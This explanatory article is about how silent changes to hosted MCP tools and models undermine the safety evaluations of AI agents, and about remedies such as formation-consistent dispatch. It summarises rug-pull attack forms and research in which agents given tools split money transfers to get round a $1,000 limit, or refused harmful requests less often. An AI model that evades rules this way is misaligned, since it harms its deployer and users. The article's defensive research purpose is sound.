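# Keeping AI agent evaluations valid when hosted tools and models change without notice

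## What an agent evaluation shows and what it depends on

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions by calling tools, usually over several steps. A tool might search a codebase, query a database or send an email. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to use and is responsible for what it does. Before doing so, the deployer normally evaluates the agent by setting it tasks, recording what happens and drawing a conclusion about how it will behave in use. If the evaluation is about harm, this is a safety conclusion, such as an upper limit on how often the agent does something it must never do.

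Deployers rarely own everything they test. The model often runs on its provider's servers, and many of the tools run on servers owned by the companies that sell the underlying services. These companies fix bugs, change defaults and replace components on their own schedules, so the results of an evaluation run in March may no longer apply to the agent in June.

### How an agent calls a tool

A software company might use a support agent to handle customers' technical problems. The company rents the agent's model from an AI provider and connects it to three hosted services: a code repository, a customer database and a ticketing system. When a customer reports that exports have failed since the last update, the agent looks up the customer's settings in the database, searches the repository for the export code and files a ticket for the engineers. The company prohibits the agent from altering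 or deleting customer records, making private code public, or putting one customer's data where another can read it.

Before the model does anything, the agent's software, called the scaffold or harness, requests a list of tools from each service. Each entry in the list is a tool definition, which consists of a name, a description and an input format. The scaffold gives the model these definitions, along with the company's instructions and the customer's message. The model then writes a call, which is just the name of a tool and some arguments. The call has no effect until the scaffold sends it to the service, where code called the handler carries it out and returns a result. The scaffold adds the result to the model's input, and the model either makes another call or writes its answer.

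Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, stress that a model forms a call from the tool's definition, while a separate process selects the program, configuration and machine that execute it. The model sees none of these, and an ordinary call doesn't identify them, so identical calls can have different effects in different weeks. Kim and Kang tested two releases of DBHub, a database tool, that a model could not tell apart by reading the definition. With read-only mode switched on, the older release still changed the database, while the newer, safer release refused the identical call in all five runs.

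Many agents now make these exchanges through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for discovering and calling tools offered by separate programs called servers. Its maintainers count close to half a billion downloads a month of their main developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The current specification, *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), includes a sample tool named "get_weather", with a one-line description and an input format that requires one piece of text, the location. The agent's software obtains such entries with a "tools/list" message and makes each call with a "tools/call" message.

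An MCP server can run on the user's own machine or on a provider's platform. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* gives a file-system server as an example of the first and the company Sentry's server as an example of the second. With a local tool, the deployer installs a particular release, and that code stays the same until someone replaces it. If the local program passes requests to a hosted service, however, that service can still change. With a remote tool, the deployer has only an endpoint, the network address at which the service answers. OpenAI's developer guide to MCP recommends official servers that service providers host themselves, and names GitHub's as one that developers can connect to. The guide also warns that "MCP servers may update tool behavior unexpectedly".

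A tool's definition and its handler can stop matching even within one run. OpenAI's system keeps the list of tools in the conversation after fetching it and does not fetch it again at each turn, so a long session can keep using old definitions after the handlers have changed. Under the July 2026 revision of MCP, any copy of a server may answer any request, so two calls a second apart can reach different versions of the code while an operator is rolling out an update. According to the revision's change log (Model Context Protocol, 2026), servers should now identify themselves in each result. This is only a partial remedy, because it is a recommendation and operators can put whatever they choose in the label.

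### What a result depends on

An agent evaluation tests a model and its harness, or scaffold, working together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* states explicitly, though people often describe it as a test of the model. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 22 agent benchmarks and estimated how well each ranking would hold up under fresh test conditions, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Rankings of fixed combinations of model and scaffold scored between 0.935 and 0.994, while rankings of the underlying models scored between 0.148 and 0.841. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing only the scaffold moved one model's reward on a customer-service benchmark by up to 0.267, on a scale from 0 to 1, and altered the order of the models. The exact size of that effect is uncertain because there were only 15 tasks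 per combination.

Both studies measured how well agents complete tasks, and neither counted prohibited actions. But a safety figure comes from the same kind of run, through the same components, so it is probably affected too. For the support agent, those components are as follows.

| What the result depends on | In the support agent | Does the deployer control it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A model rented by name from an AI provider | Only the choice of name |
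| Instructions and scaffold | The company's own prompt and software | Yes |
| Tool definitions | The lists that the three services send | No, though it can leave tools out |
| Handlers | Code on the services' machines | No |
| Data behind the tools | Customer records, source code, old tickets | Partly; staff and customers alter it daily |
| Permissions | Access tokens and approval rules | Mostly; each service decides what a token allows |
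| Grader | A script that inspects the records after each run | Yes, unless it relies on a rented model |

The rows interact. For example, an MCP server may show a caller only the tools that the caller's permissions cover, so a new access token can change what the model reads as well as what it can do. OpenAI's guide describes the controls available to the deployer: a list of allowed tools, a rule about which calls need a person's approval, and the token itself. These limit what a changed handler can reach, but they don't prevent the handler from changing.

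Data can matter as much as code because the model reads what the tools return. For example, a customer's ticket may contain text that changes what the model does.

The grader, which is the code, model or person that decides whether a run passed, deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes a medical benchmark, MedAgentBench, in which the agent tries to write to a patient's record. The environment reports that the write took place even though no record changes, and the grader scores the agent's message. That score depends on what the tool reported rather than what it did. Anthropic's guide separates the transcript of a run from its outcome for the same reason. An agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The support agent's grader checks the database, the repository and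 the tickets directly.

### What 300 clean runs establish

Suppose the company draws 300 different requests at random from a pool modelled on its real support traffic. It runs the agent once on each, resetting the test copies of the database, repository and ticketing system every time. The grader finds no prohibited action in any run. This result does not establish that the agent never takes prohibited actions.

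Let *p* be the true rate, the share of such runs in which the agent would take a prohibited action if the company could go on testing forever. The chance that a single run is clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest rate that still sits reasonably well with a clean record, set that chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and

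*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three. With 300 runs the upper limit is 3/300, or 1 per cent; the exact calculation gives 0.99 per cent. If the true rate were 1 per cent or more, 300 clean runs in a row would occur less than one time in twenty. Medicine has long used the rule. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged it on surgeons who were reporting series of operations without a single death, and advised using it for samples above 30. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to AI safety tests and finds that at least 299 clean trials are needed to keep the chance of passing a system with a 1 per cent harm rate below 5 per cent.

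A limit of one per cent is not especially reassuring, because if the support agent handles 2,000 requests a month, it could still take as many as 20 prohibited actions a month despite the clean test. Even that limit holds only under certain conditions.

The runs must be independent. If the company had instead written 30 requests and run each ten times, the ten repeats would tend to succeed or fail together and provide less information than ten new requests. As a first approximation, Kaur gives the standard correction, which divides the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs per group and *ρ* is the correlation within a group. With *m* = 10 and a modest *ρ* of 0.1, 300 runs are equivalent to about 158 independent ones, and the limit rises to roughly 1.9 per cent. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) lists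 near-zero results that AI developers have published. One comes from repeated attempts at a single task, and others count tasks on which the system had up to 30 tries, so none of these counts can be used directly in a formula for independent trials.

The result also depends on how reliably the grader detects prohibited actions. If it detects only four in five, a 1 per cent limit on detected actions means a 1.25 per cent limit on actual ones.

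The most important condition is that deployment resembles the test. The 300 runs sample one pool of requests and one configuration of the agent, and the limit applies only to those. Kaur checked whether test requests resemble real ones by comparing two public sets of adversarial prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. That comparison covers ordinary use but not real attacks, which the prompts may resemble more closely. Still, a deployer has to justify the claim that deployment resembles the test.

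### What a later change does to the conclusion

The company's reasoning has two premises. The first is that, with 95 per cent confidence, the tested configuration takes a prohibited action in at most 1 per cent of runs. The second is that the agent now in service has the same configuration and faces similar requests, or differs only in ways that do not change the rate. Together, they imply that the agent in service also takes a prohibited action in at most 1 per cent of runs.

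Suppose the database company now rewrites a handler. The first premise is still true, because it describes the agent that existed on the day of the test. The second premise is no longer justified, so the conclusion is no longer supported. Kaur argues that when test and deployment prompts differ, a clean test places no upper limit on the rate in deployment unless some assumption links the two. The same holds when configurations differ. The new rate could be 40 per cent, and the results of the 300 old runs would be the same.

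The conclusion may still be true after a change. Showing that it is false would require evidence that the new rate exceeds 1 per cent, and a change alone is not evidence of that. If the company had tested with DBHub's older release and then moved to the newer one, the agent would probably have become safer, but the company could not conclude this from its 300 runs.

After a tool changes, a deployer can sometimes argue that the earlier evaluation still supports a weaker claim. Suppose that only one handler changed, that its definition stayed the same, and that the agent calls it in 6 per cent of runs. In the other 94 per cent, the agent behaves as before, provided the tool leaves nothing behind that affects those runs. At worst, every run that calls the new handler fails, and the limit on the overall failure rate rises from 1 per cent to 1 + 6 = 7 per cent. The 6 per cent is itself an estimate,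 which adds a little more doubt. This argument does not work if the definition changed, because the model normally reads every tool's definition in every run, even when it never calls the tool.

### Silent changes

All of this assumes that the company knows something has changed. A silent change is a change to a hosted tool or model that can affect the agent and that the deployer gets no usable notice of. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses a similar term for changes to AI models that materially affect what users see and are not publicly disclosed. That covers much more than retraining, since a provider can also alter hidden instructions, safety filters or the routing of requests without changing the model's public name. The definition here is wider because it includes tools and covers any change that *can* affect the agent. A deployer who has not retested cannot know whether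 a change did affect it.

Some notices that a specification provides for are still not usable. An MCP server that supports change notices should send one to subscribed clients when its list of tools changes. The notice doesn't include what changed, so the client has to fetch the list again to find out. If a developer rewrites a tool's handler without changing the tool's definition, the list stays the same, and the specification provides no message for that case.

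An announced update breaks the second premise too, but the deployer learns what changed and when, and can retest or hold back. After a silent change, the company keeps citing the 1 per cent limit in good faith because it doesn't know anything has changed.

An agent's results in deployment can also differ from its test results when the agent hasn't changed. Customers may start asking for different things, for example because the company has launched a product that the test pool never covered. This makes the test less representative of deployment, but no provider caused it, and the company can see the change in its own request logs.

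An evaluation's result also depends on chance, because agents vary from run to run. Anthropic notes that a task which passes once may fail the next time. If the support agent's true rate of prohibited actions were 0.5 per cent of runs, it would complete 300 runs without one about 22 per cent of the time. A repeat of the test would then have a 78 per cent chance of producing at least one prohibited action, even if nothing had changed. Some providers let a deployer reduce this variation by fixing a random seed or setting the model's "temperature", which controls randomness, to zero. As Abraham and Bucknall point out, these settings make the output of one fixed version of a model more consistent. They do not guarantee that the provider is still serving that version.

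## How hosted tools change, and how often

A deployer can easily find some changes to a hosted tool by asking the server for its list of tools and comparing it with the list from the day of the test. Changes that don't alter the list are the most likely to go unnoticed.

### What the deployer could see

When a tool's definition is rewritten, the change is visible in the server's tool list. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPEvol-Bench*, examined the published histories of 515 MCP servers, then had language models make the same kinds of changes to real servers. In one altered server, which looks up Chinese train tickets, the ticket tool keeps its name but gains a minimum-price input, and the text about the departure station now mentions another tool that supplies station codes. A model reading the new text may make a call it never made in testing.

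Hosted servers can also add or remove tools. Model Context Protocol's *Notifications*, from the official TypeScript developer kit, includes an example in which a running server registers a reporting tool, changes its description to "Run the weekly report and email it", and then disables it. For the support agent, additions are the bigger worry. If the database company introduced a tool for merging duplicate customer records, the agent could alter records in a way that wasn't possible in any of its 300 test runs, unless its owner had restricted it to a list of allowed tools.

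Comparing tool lists doesn't reveal a new handler behind the same definition. For example, Kim and Kang compared two DBHub releases, only one of which enforced read-only mode. The operator of a hosted server could replace one release with the other overnight, and the lists would still match.

An endpoint can also move to another host. A deployer might learn of this from the public MCP registry, a directory where developers publish their servers' names, descriptions and addresses. In *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found three servers from one publisher that had moved within a month. The old addresses had begun to return authentication errors, so a client that had saved them would have noticed. If an operator instead forwards requests from the old address, calls keep working and the client may not notice the move.

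Changes in data and dependencies are even harder to see, because they can occur when nobody has touched the tool. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 published servers at fixed versions on their own machine and repeated the same requests over eleven weeks. Of the 59 tools, 7 changed their responses. One of the seven recommends pages from Amazon's cloud documentation. Its answers differed from the first ones by 0.10 after a day, 0.54 after 22 days and 1.00 after 55, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). The server's version number stayed the same throughout, and the researchers traced the change to the documentation service that the tool queries.

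Three of the other tools changed when the researchers reinstalled the tools' servers at the same version numbers. Those servers accept a range of versions of a library that checks inputs, and the library's version was not fixed. The altered responses were all error messages, which agents read when deciding what to try next.

### Maintenance, accident and abuse

Most of these changes are probably routine maintenance, but some are accidents. During the same study, someone renamed a folder on the researchers' machine and left a link at the old location. A file-system server then listed a second directory as accessible, although the server's code and launch settings had not changed.

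A few changes may be deliberate. In a "rug pull", a server gains approval with harmless tools, and its owner or an intruder then makes them harmful. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes several forms:

- replacing a description after a security review
- redirecting the endpoint to an attacker's server
- adding a back door to the code behind an unchanged interface
- updating a dependency to a malicious version
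- making a series of small changes, none of which would raise an alarm alone

Each of these resembles something that honest developers do, so the kind of change is weak evidence of motive. *MCPThreatHive* (2026), a study of threat intelligence for MCP, attributes the exposure to the protocol itself, which has no built-in way to pin a tool description to one version.

An honest bug fix invalidates the evidence that the support agent stays within its 1 per cent limit just as a malicious change does. Motive does affect what the deployer does next. If a server's owner has turned hostile, the server needs to be disconnected. Another 300 test runs wouldn't help, because an attacker could behave well until they were over.

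### A census of the public registry

Researchers have demonstrated rug pulls in the lab, but this doesn't show how often servers change in practice. To study this, Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, downloaded the entire public registry in August 2026. It held 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records, the oldest from September 2025. Of the servers, 8,900 had more than one version. Kraishan compared each version with the next on the three things the registry records for every version: the server's description, software packages and remote endpoints.

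Of those 8,900 servers, 51.1 per cent changed at least one of the three, and 40.6 per cent made at least one change that was silent in Kraishan's sense, meaning that the identifiers stayed the same while the wording or the destination changed. And 370 servers (4.2 per cent) moved a remote endpoint to a different host but kept their registry name.

Most of the 40.6 per cent comes from rewritten descriptions, which affected 36.4 per cent of the servers and which Kraishan always classes as silent. Only about 4 per cent of servers had silent changes but no rewritten description. The description is a summary of the server, which the registry limits to 100 characters (Bharti, 2026, *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*), and is separate from the tool definitions that a model reads. A server whose only change was a corrected typing error in its summary therefore counts towards the 40.6 per cent,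 even though the correction affects no agent.

The census also misses changes that do affect agents. None of the registry's 72,606 records contains a tool definition, because the record format has no place for one, so a developer could rewrite every tool on a hosted server without leaving a trace in the registry. Model Context Protocol also gives tool definitions no version field. The true rate of silent changes, as a deployer would count them, could therefore be higher or lower than 40.6 per cent.

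Kraishan did not show that any of the 370 redirections was malicious and expects that most were ordinary migrations, but nobody can tell a migration from a takeover by reading the registry. A scan of the source code of 14,353 servers for one type of abuse, hidden instructions in tool descriptions, found no cases. This is only mildly reassuring, because the scanner recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 code repositories and looked for known patterns. Such a scan would also miss a rug pull, in which a server that is harmless when scanned turns malicious later.

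The same scanner looked for security weaknesses, and servers with silent changes had 2.96 times the odds of a serious finding. Kraishan's explanation is that careless development produces both the silent changes and the weaknesses. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the amount of code, although larger projects had more findings. When Kraishan checked 294 of the findings by hand, 56 per cent were correct. The result may help a deployer choose which servers to examine first, but it isn't evidence that the changes introduced the weaknesses.

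### What notice MCP gives

MCP servers that support change notices send one to subscribed clients when their list of tools changes. According to *Class ToolsCapability*, a page in MCP's official C# SDK documentation, the notice covers tools that are added, removed or modified. In the TypeScript SDK, editing a tool through the standard interface triggers the notice automatically.

A client can still miss a notice that tools have changed. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the July 2026 revision removed servers' means of resending messages after a broken connection. Restarting a server to install a new release usually breaks its connections, so the notice may be lost just when the tools change. Some clients also receive the notice and do nothing. *MCP*, a user thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, is about this failure in the middle of a session.

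The revision also requires servers to attach a lifetime to every tool list. A client may reuse its copy of the list for that long, which is five minutes in the specification's example. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) calls the lifetime a "freshness hint, not a guarantee", because the tools may change before it ends. Clients may also keep using an expired list if the server fails to respond. According to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, the official Python kit sets the lifetime to zero by default, which marks the list as out of date immediately, but each client decides whether to honour that.

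An ordinary client that fetches the tool list on time gives the model current definitions, but it doesn't compare them with the old ones, so it doesn't alert the deployer to changes. The notice that the list has changed doesn't specify what changed, and changing only the code that runs a tool triggers no notice.

MCP doesn't require advance warning either. The July revision came with a policy requiring at least twelve months between the deprecation of a feature and its removal, but the policy covers only features of the protocol itself. The company behind the support agent's ticketing service could remove a tool without notice and still comply with the policy.

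### Remote endpoints after the July 2026 revision

The revision itself gave operators a reason to change their servers. It removed the handshake, an opening exchange in which client and server agreed on a protocol version. A client that supports only the new version can't connect to a server that supports only the old one, and each operator decides when to update.

Wang and colleagues tested how many servers had moved to the new protocol, using 1,000 remote endpoints drawn at random from the registry. On 24 October 2026, and again on 24 November, they sent each endpoint an old-style and a new-style request, without credentials and without calling any tools. In October, 626 endpoints gave an answer that revealed which protocol they used, and 79.7 per cent of these answered only the old-style request. In November, 549 did so, and the share was 72.9 per cent. Part of that fall reflects endpoints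 that had stopped giving a usable answer.

A cleaner comparison uses only the 422 endpoints that answered just the old protocol in October and still gave a usable answer in November. By November, 27 of these answered the new protocol, 16 of them under a single domain. All 16 had demanded authentication when sent the new-style request in October, so they may already have supported the new protocol. Excluding every endpoint that had responded this way leaves 10 of 386 that switched, or 2.6 per cent in a month, which suggests that most operators have yet to migrate.

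Moving to the new protocol need not change what a tool does, but an operator has to update the server to make the move, and the update may include other changes. Of the 27 servers that moved, 22 also reported a different server version number in November, compared with 77 of the 395 that stayed with the old protocol. In total, 99 of the 422 servers, or 23 per cent, changed their version label within a month. This is probably the closest available figure to an update rate for hosted servers, although operators can change either the label or the code without changing the other.

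Checking addresses would have revealed almost none of this. In November, the registry still listed the same address for 984 of the 1,000 endpoints and a different one for only six. Wang and colleagues could not see whether the code behind an unchanged address had changed.

The number of endpoints that the researchers could not reach also rose, from 40 to 119, and 47 of the November failures came from faulty encrypted connections at one host. Liu and colleagues found a steeper loss among servers on the hosting platform Smithery, where the share that worked fell from 72.7 to 52.0 per cent over twelve weeks.

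### Why the published rates differ

The studies give very different answers to what sounds like one question.

| Study | What it counts | What qualifies as a change | Time span | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Registry servers with at least two versions | A different description, package or endpoint in the registry | Up to 11 months | 51.1% |
| Bharti | Servers already in the registry at the start | Any difference in the server's registry record | 30 days | 11.9% |
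| Liu and colleagues | Tools in the first versions of 515 published servers | Modified or dropped by the latest version | Each server's whole history | 54.6% |
| Chen and colleagues | Tools on 16 servers run at fixed versions | Different responses to identical requests | 11 weeks | 7 of 59 |
| Wang and colleagues | Remote endpoints using only the old protocol in October and still giving a usable answer in November | A different version label | 31 days | 99 of 422 |

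Seven of 59 is 11.9 per cent, which matches Bharti's figure by coincidence. One figure is the share of tools that answered differently, and the other is the share of servers whose directory entry had changed.

Counting different servers can by itself more than halve the rate of change. Kraishan's 51.1 per cent covers only servers with more than one version, because the others had no later version to compare. The servers that changed make up 21 per cent of the whole registry.

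The measured rate of change also depends on when a study starts observing servers and for how long, even within the same field of the same registry. Kraishan found rewritten descriptions on 36.4 per cent of servers with several versions, or 15 per cent of all servers, while Bharti found them on 3.3 per cent of servers within 30 days. Kraishan's records span up to eleven months and include the first days after publication, when many developers are still correcting their entries. Among servers that changed at all, the median time to the first change was less than a day. Bharti followed servers that were already listed, so part of that early editing had finished before the count began.

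Deployers most need to know how often operators of hosted servers change a handler while its definition stays the same, and the table has no figure for this. The registry also doesn't cover every server. In *MCP-Eco*, Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) searched directories, package registries and public code and found 78,302 projects that appeared to be MCP servers, several times the number in Kraishan's census. The median server in that census had one star on GitHub, a code-sharing site where developers use stars to mark projects they like. The support agent's three services belong to established companies with paying customers, and they may change more or less often than a hobby project.

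## How a changed tool can overturn a safety conclusion

A change to a hosted tool can lead an agent into prohibited actions in three ways. A rewritten definition can prompt the model to make a call it never made in testing. A new handler can make the same call do something different. A tool can also return a wrong value without an error, and the agent then acts on that value. In all three cases, the deployer's own instructions, software and permissions do not change.

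### A new definition and a different choice

Suppose the support agent's ticketing service adds a sentence to the description of its tool for filing tickets, advising users to link similar tickets so customers can follow progress together. This is good advice for most of the service's users. The scaffold fetches the new tool list, and the model reads it along with a complaint about failed exports. The model finds another customer's ticket about the same fault and links the two. The handler hasn't changed, but the link lets each customer read the other's details. This never happened in the 300 test runs because nothing in the old description suggested linking tickets.

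Liu and colleagues recorded a harmless case of the same kind with their altered train-ticket server. An agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. With the original definition, it searched by city, found the trains between all stations, and earned full marks. The new definition pointed to a tool for looking up station codes, so the agent looked up one code for each city and searched only between those two stations. Its score fell to 5 out of 10, although the new definition was accurate and the ticket tool still worked.

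The example comes from MCPEvol-Bench, a test of how well agents cope with changing tools. In the 9,273 past versions examined, servers tended to gain tools, inputs and longer descriptions over time. MCPEvol-Bench uses this history to define 11 kinds of change: four to the set of tools, four to a tool's inputs, and three to descriptions only. For the test, a language model applied these changes to 123 servers, one per round, while keeping the original functions working.

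Twelve models attempted 201 tasks with the original servers, then after three rounds of changes and after five. Another model scored how fully they completed each task on a scale of 1 to 10. GPT-5.4's score fell 13.7 per cent, from 7.23 to 6.24, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell 14.4 per cent, from 7.22 to 6.18. Claude Opus 4.6's fell only about 5 per cent. Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 3.84 to 3.93, but it already did most tasks badly, so its score had little room to fall.

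Adding a tool lowered scores the most, by 0.96 points on average, and rewriting a tool's description lowered them by 0.81. Deleting a tool reduced them by only 0.13, and removing inputs or replacing a tool made almost no difference. Deletions probably had little effect because the model that made them mostly removed things the tasks didn't need. A deployer who watches only for tools that disappear will miss the changes that did the most harm here. Checking that calls are valid would not have helped much either, because planning errors and reasoning errors each rose by about a third, while malformed calls and unsuitable choices of tool did not rise significantly.

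Liu and colleagues also tested three models on 86 tasks using 50 real past versions of servers. The models scored between 4.1 and 12.3 per cent lower on the past versions than on the current ones, so the real updates had improved the agents' performance on these tasks. Liu and colleagues take this as confirmation of their simulated results, but those showed the opposite effect. The models likely did worse on the past versions partly because Liu and colleagues wrote and screened the tasks with particular versions of the tools, so any other version, older or newer, suits the tasks less well. Some of the 13.7 and 14.4 per cent may have the same cause.

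More importantly, MCPEvol-Bench measures task success, which is a poor guide to safety. In *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, two models running in the same harness each completed 97.2 per cent of a set of harmless tasks, but their rates of unsafe outcomes on the matching dangerous tasks differed by 39.3 percentage points. An agent that becomes worse at its tasks after an update might do more harm, or it might fail before it can do any.

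The best evidence that tool definitions affect safety comes from Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*. They gave a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, the same harmful requests in two settings. It refused 58 per cent of them as a plain chatbot, but 3 per cent as an agent with a role, instructions for using tools and a set of tool definitions.

To find out which addition was responsible, Pan and colleagues examined the model's internal activations. Earlier research had found a direction in a model's activations that is associated with refusing, so each request can be scored by how far its activations point in that direction. To measure how well this score separates harmful requests from harmless ones, they calculated the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and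 1 is perfect separation.

| What the model reads | Separation of harmful and harmless requests |
|---|---|
| The request alone, as a chatbot | 0.927 |
| With a role description | 0.933 |
| With instructions for using tools as well | 0.891 |
| With tool definitions as well | 0.740 |
| The same definitions, rewritten as plain text | 0.885 |
| The original format, with nonsense words in place of real ones | 0.776 |

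The definitions caused most of the loss of separation, mainly through their format. Models normally receive definitions in JSON, a structured notation. Rewriting them as ordinary text, with the same names and explanations, restored most of the separation, while replacing the words with nonsense restored little. Two other small models showed the same pattern. The paper's suggested explanation is that training teaches models to associate JSON with taking action.

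This result is a reason to retest when a scaffold or model provider changes how it presents tool definitions to the model, which can happen without any change to the tools. It gives no reason to expect refusals to collapse after an ordinary update, which changes a definition's wording but not its notation. The effect is probably not confined to small models. Across four agents, including ones running GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash, the average refusal rate was 23.8 per cent. It rose to 45.0 per cent when the model first judged each request with the structured definitions in view, and to 70.6 per cent when it did so with plain-text definitions.

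### The same call with a different effect

GitHub's MCP server has a tool for creating code repositories, with an optional field that makes the new repository private. A call that gives a name and omits this field creates a private repository in release 1.4 but a public one in release 1.3. Kim and Kang confirmed this by running both releases against a local program that recorded the requests, so they created no real repositories. GitHub had made the default safer, so the difference is dangerous only when the server goes back from 1.4 to 1.3.

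Suppose the support agent sometimes creates a scratch repository, copies the export code into it and tries to reproduce a customer's fault. The company tested it with release 1.4. A rollback could then cause a leak as follows:

1. The scaffold fetches the definition from release 1.4, and the model learns that new repositories are private unless it asks otherwise.
2. The model writes a call that contains only a name.
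3. The operator finds an unrelated fault in release 1.4 and restores release 1.3 at the same address.
4. The scaffold sends the call. Release 1.3 accepts it, creates a public repository and reports success.
5. The agent copies private code into the repository, where anyone can read it.

If the agent does this in 5 per cent of its 2,000 monthly requests, and the scaffold keeps using its saved definitions throughout a three-day rollback, about ten repositories become public. The rate of prohibited actions during those three days is around 5 per cent, well above the test's upper limit of 1 per cent.

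GitHub's definition differs between the two releases, so fetching the list again would show the model the older text. Fetching it again protects only calls that the model hasn't written yet. Kim and Kang tested calls that were already written, using GPT-5.6 Sol, a model hosted by OpenAI, and an artificial tool that sent something to a default recipient. While each call waited for permission, they changed the default, and the server announced that its tools had changed. All 12 calls still went to the new recipient, so someone could approve sending to one recipient and have the call go to a different one.

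A partial rollout can cause the same mismatch. In another of their experiments, two copies of each GitHub release ran behind a program that distributed calls at random. Whenever a call written from the 1.4 definition reached a copy of 1.3, the call requested a public repository. Keeping each session on one release prevented this, as did writing the privacy field into every call.

The company could easily build that last fix into its scaffold, but the fix works only for fields that somebody has thought of. When Kim and Kang used prompts to make a model fill in the safe value, 9 of the 16 completed calls still went to a release other than the one whose definition the model had read.

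The two DBHub releases differ in the same way, and so do releases of two other products:

| Tool | The call | Older release | Newer release | Did the definition change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Create a repository, without the privacy field | Public repository | Private repository | Yes |
| Azure, Microsoft's cloud service | Create a data store, without the network field | Open to the public network | Closed to it | Yes |
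| Reference Git server | Compare code, with an argument that doubles as a command option | Writes a file | Refuses | No |
| DBHub | Change a database in read-only mode | Changes it | Refuses | No |

The newer release is safer in all four products, largely because Kim and Kang drew on published security fixes and safer defaults. The cases prove that an identical call can have opposite effects, but they don't show how often an update makes a tool more dangerous.

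A call's result can change even when the code behind it doesn't. With a task tool called OpenClaw, Kim and Kang had a model request the task list in an empty session. After a reconnection, the same call returned a task belonging to another session in all three runs, although the tool definitions were identical throughout. In the support agent's ticketing system, a similar error could show one customer's tickets to another.

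### Violations that a handler was preventing

The support agent's grader inspects the database after each run, so it misses any attempted change that was blocked. Suppose the agent tried to alter a customer's record in 20 of the 300 runs and the database service blocked every attempt. The company would still see 300 clean runs, but 20 of them would be clean only because of the service's handler. If the service then went back to a handler that doesn't block such changes, like the one in the older DBHub release, the same attempts would succeed even though the model's behavior was no worse than before.

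Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) show in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* that the gap between attempts and outcomes can be large. They asked two open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, to transfer money in a simulated bank. The rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and prohibited splitting a larger sum to get round the limit. Some requests were plain, while others described the transfer as an internal adjustment, an emergency or an order from an administrator, or required arithmetic first. Each model handled the requests in three settings: with no tools, with tools that blocked violations, and with tools that let them through. There were 1,500 runs in all.

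With no tools, Llama never proposed breaking the rules, and Mistral did so in at most 18 per cent of cases for any type of request. (The paper's abstract reports a perfect record for both models, but its results contradict this.) With tools, Llama broke the rules or tried to in 63 per cent of the plain requests and 85 per cent of the "internal adjustments". Mistral's rates ranged from zero for plain requests to 76 per cent for the adjustments. Asked to move $2,000 as an internal correction, one model refused when it had no tools. With tools, it made two transfers of $1,000 when they allowed it, and tried to send the full $2,000 when they didn't.

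For requests that required arithmetic, Llama attempted a violation in 82 per cent of cases in the setting that blocked violations, but completed one in only 41 per cent in the setting that allowed them. Yu and colleagues conclude that counting only completed violations understates the risk. Because the two rates come from different settings, the difference between them doesn't measure how many calls were blocked, and the paper doesn't fully explain it. Both models are also well behind current ones. But logging refused calls takes a deployer little work, and without that log it can't tell whether a clean result means that the model attempted no violations or that the service blocked them.

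### Deciding whether a new release may run an old call

Kim and Kang propose a remedy called formation-consistent dispatch, which ties each call to the version of the tool whose definition the model read. It works in four steps:

1. When the model writes a call, the agent's software stores the arguments, the definition, and the identity and settings of the program behind the tool.
2. A checking program predicts what the call would do under one named successor release. It uses a profile, which is a set of rules, reviewed by a person, for working out a handler's effects from its source code.
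3. If every predicted effect is within what the call has permission to do, the software records that release as an acceptable substitute. Nobody can add another substitute to that call later.
4. A gateway sends the call to the original release if it is still running, and to the substitute only after the original has shut down completely. Just before the call takes effect, a last check confirms that the program is the recorded one. If it isn't, the call stops and the model has to write a new one.

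The method is safe if the following holds:

actual effects ⊆ predicted effects ⊆ permitted effects

Software can check that the predicted effects are all permitted, but not that the prediction covers everything the handler does. That depends on the person who reviewed the profile, and the software would not catch an effect the reviewer missed.

Kim and Kang compared the method with simpler rules on six calls to GitHub's server. The model wrote all six under release 1.4. Three explicitly set the repository to private, and three omitted that field. Release 1.4 then shut down, leaving release 1.3.

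| Rule | Explicitly private calls completed | Calls without the field completed | Calls that needed fresh approval | Public repositories requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact pinning: only release 1.4 may run the calls | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Block release 1.3 for all waiting calls | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Approve release 1.3 for all waiting calls | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Formation-consistent dispatch | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 | 0 |

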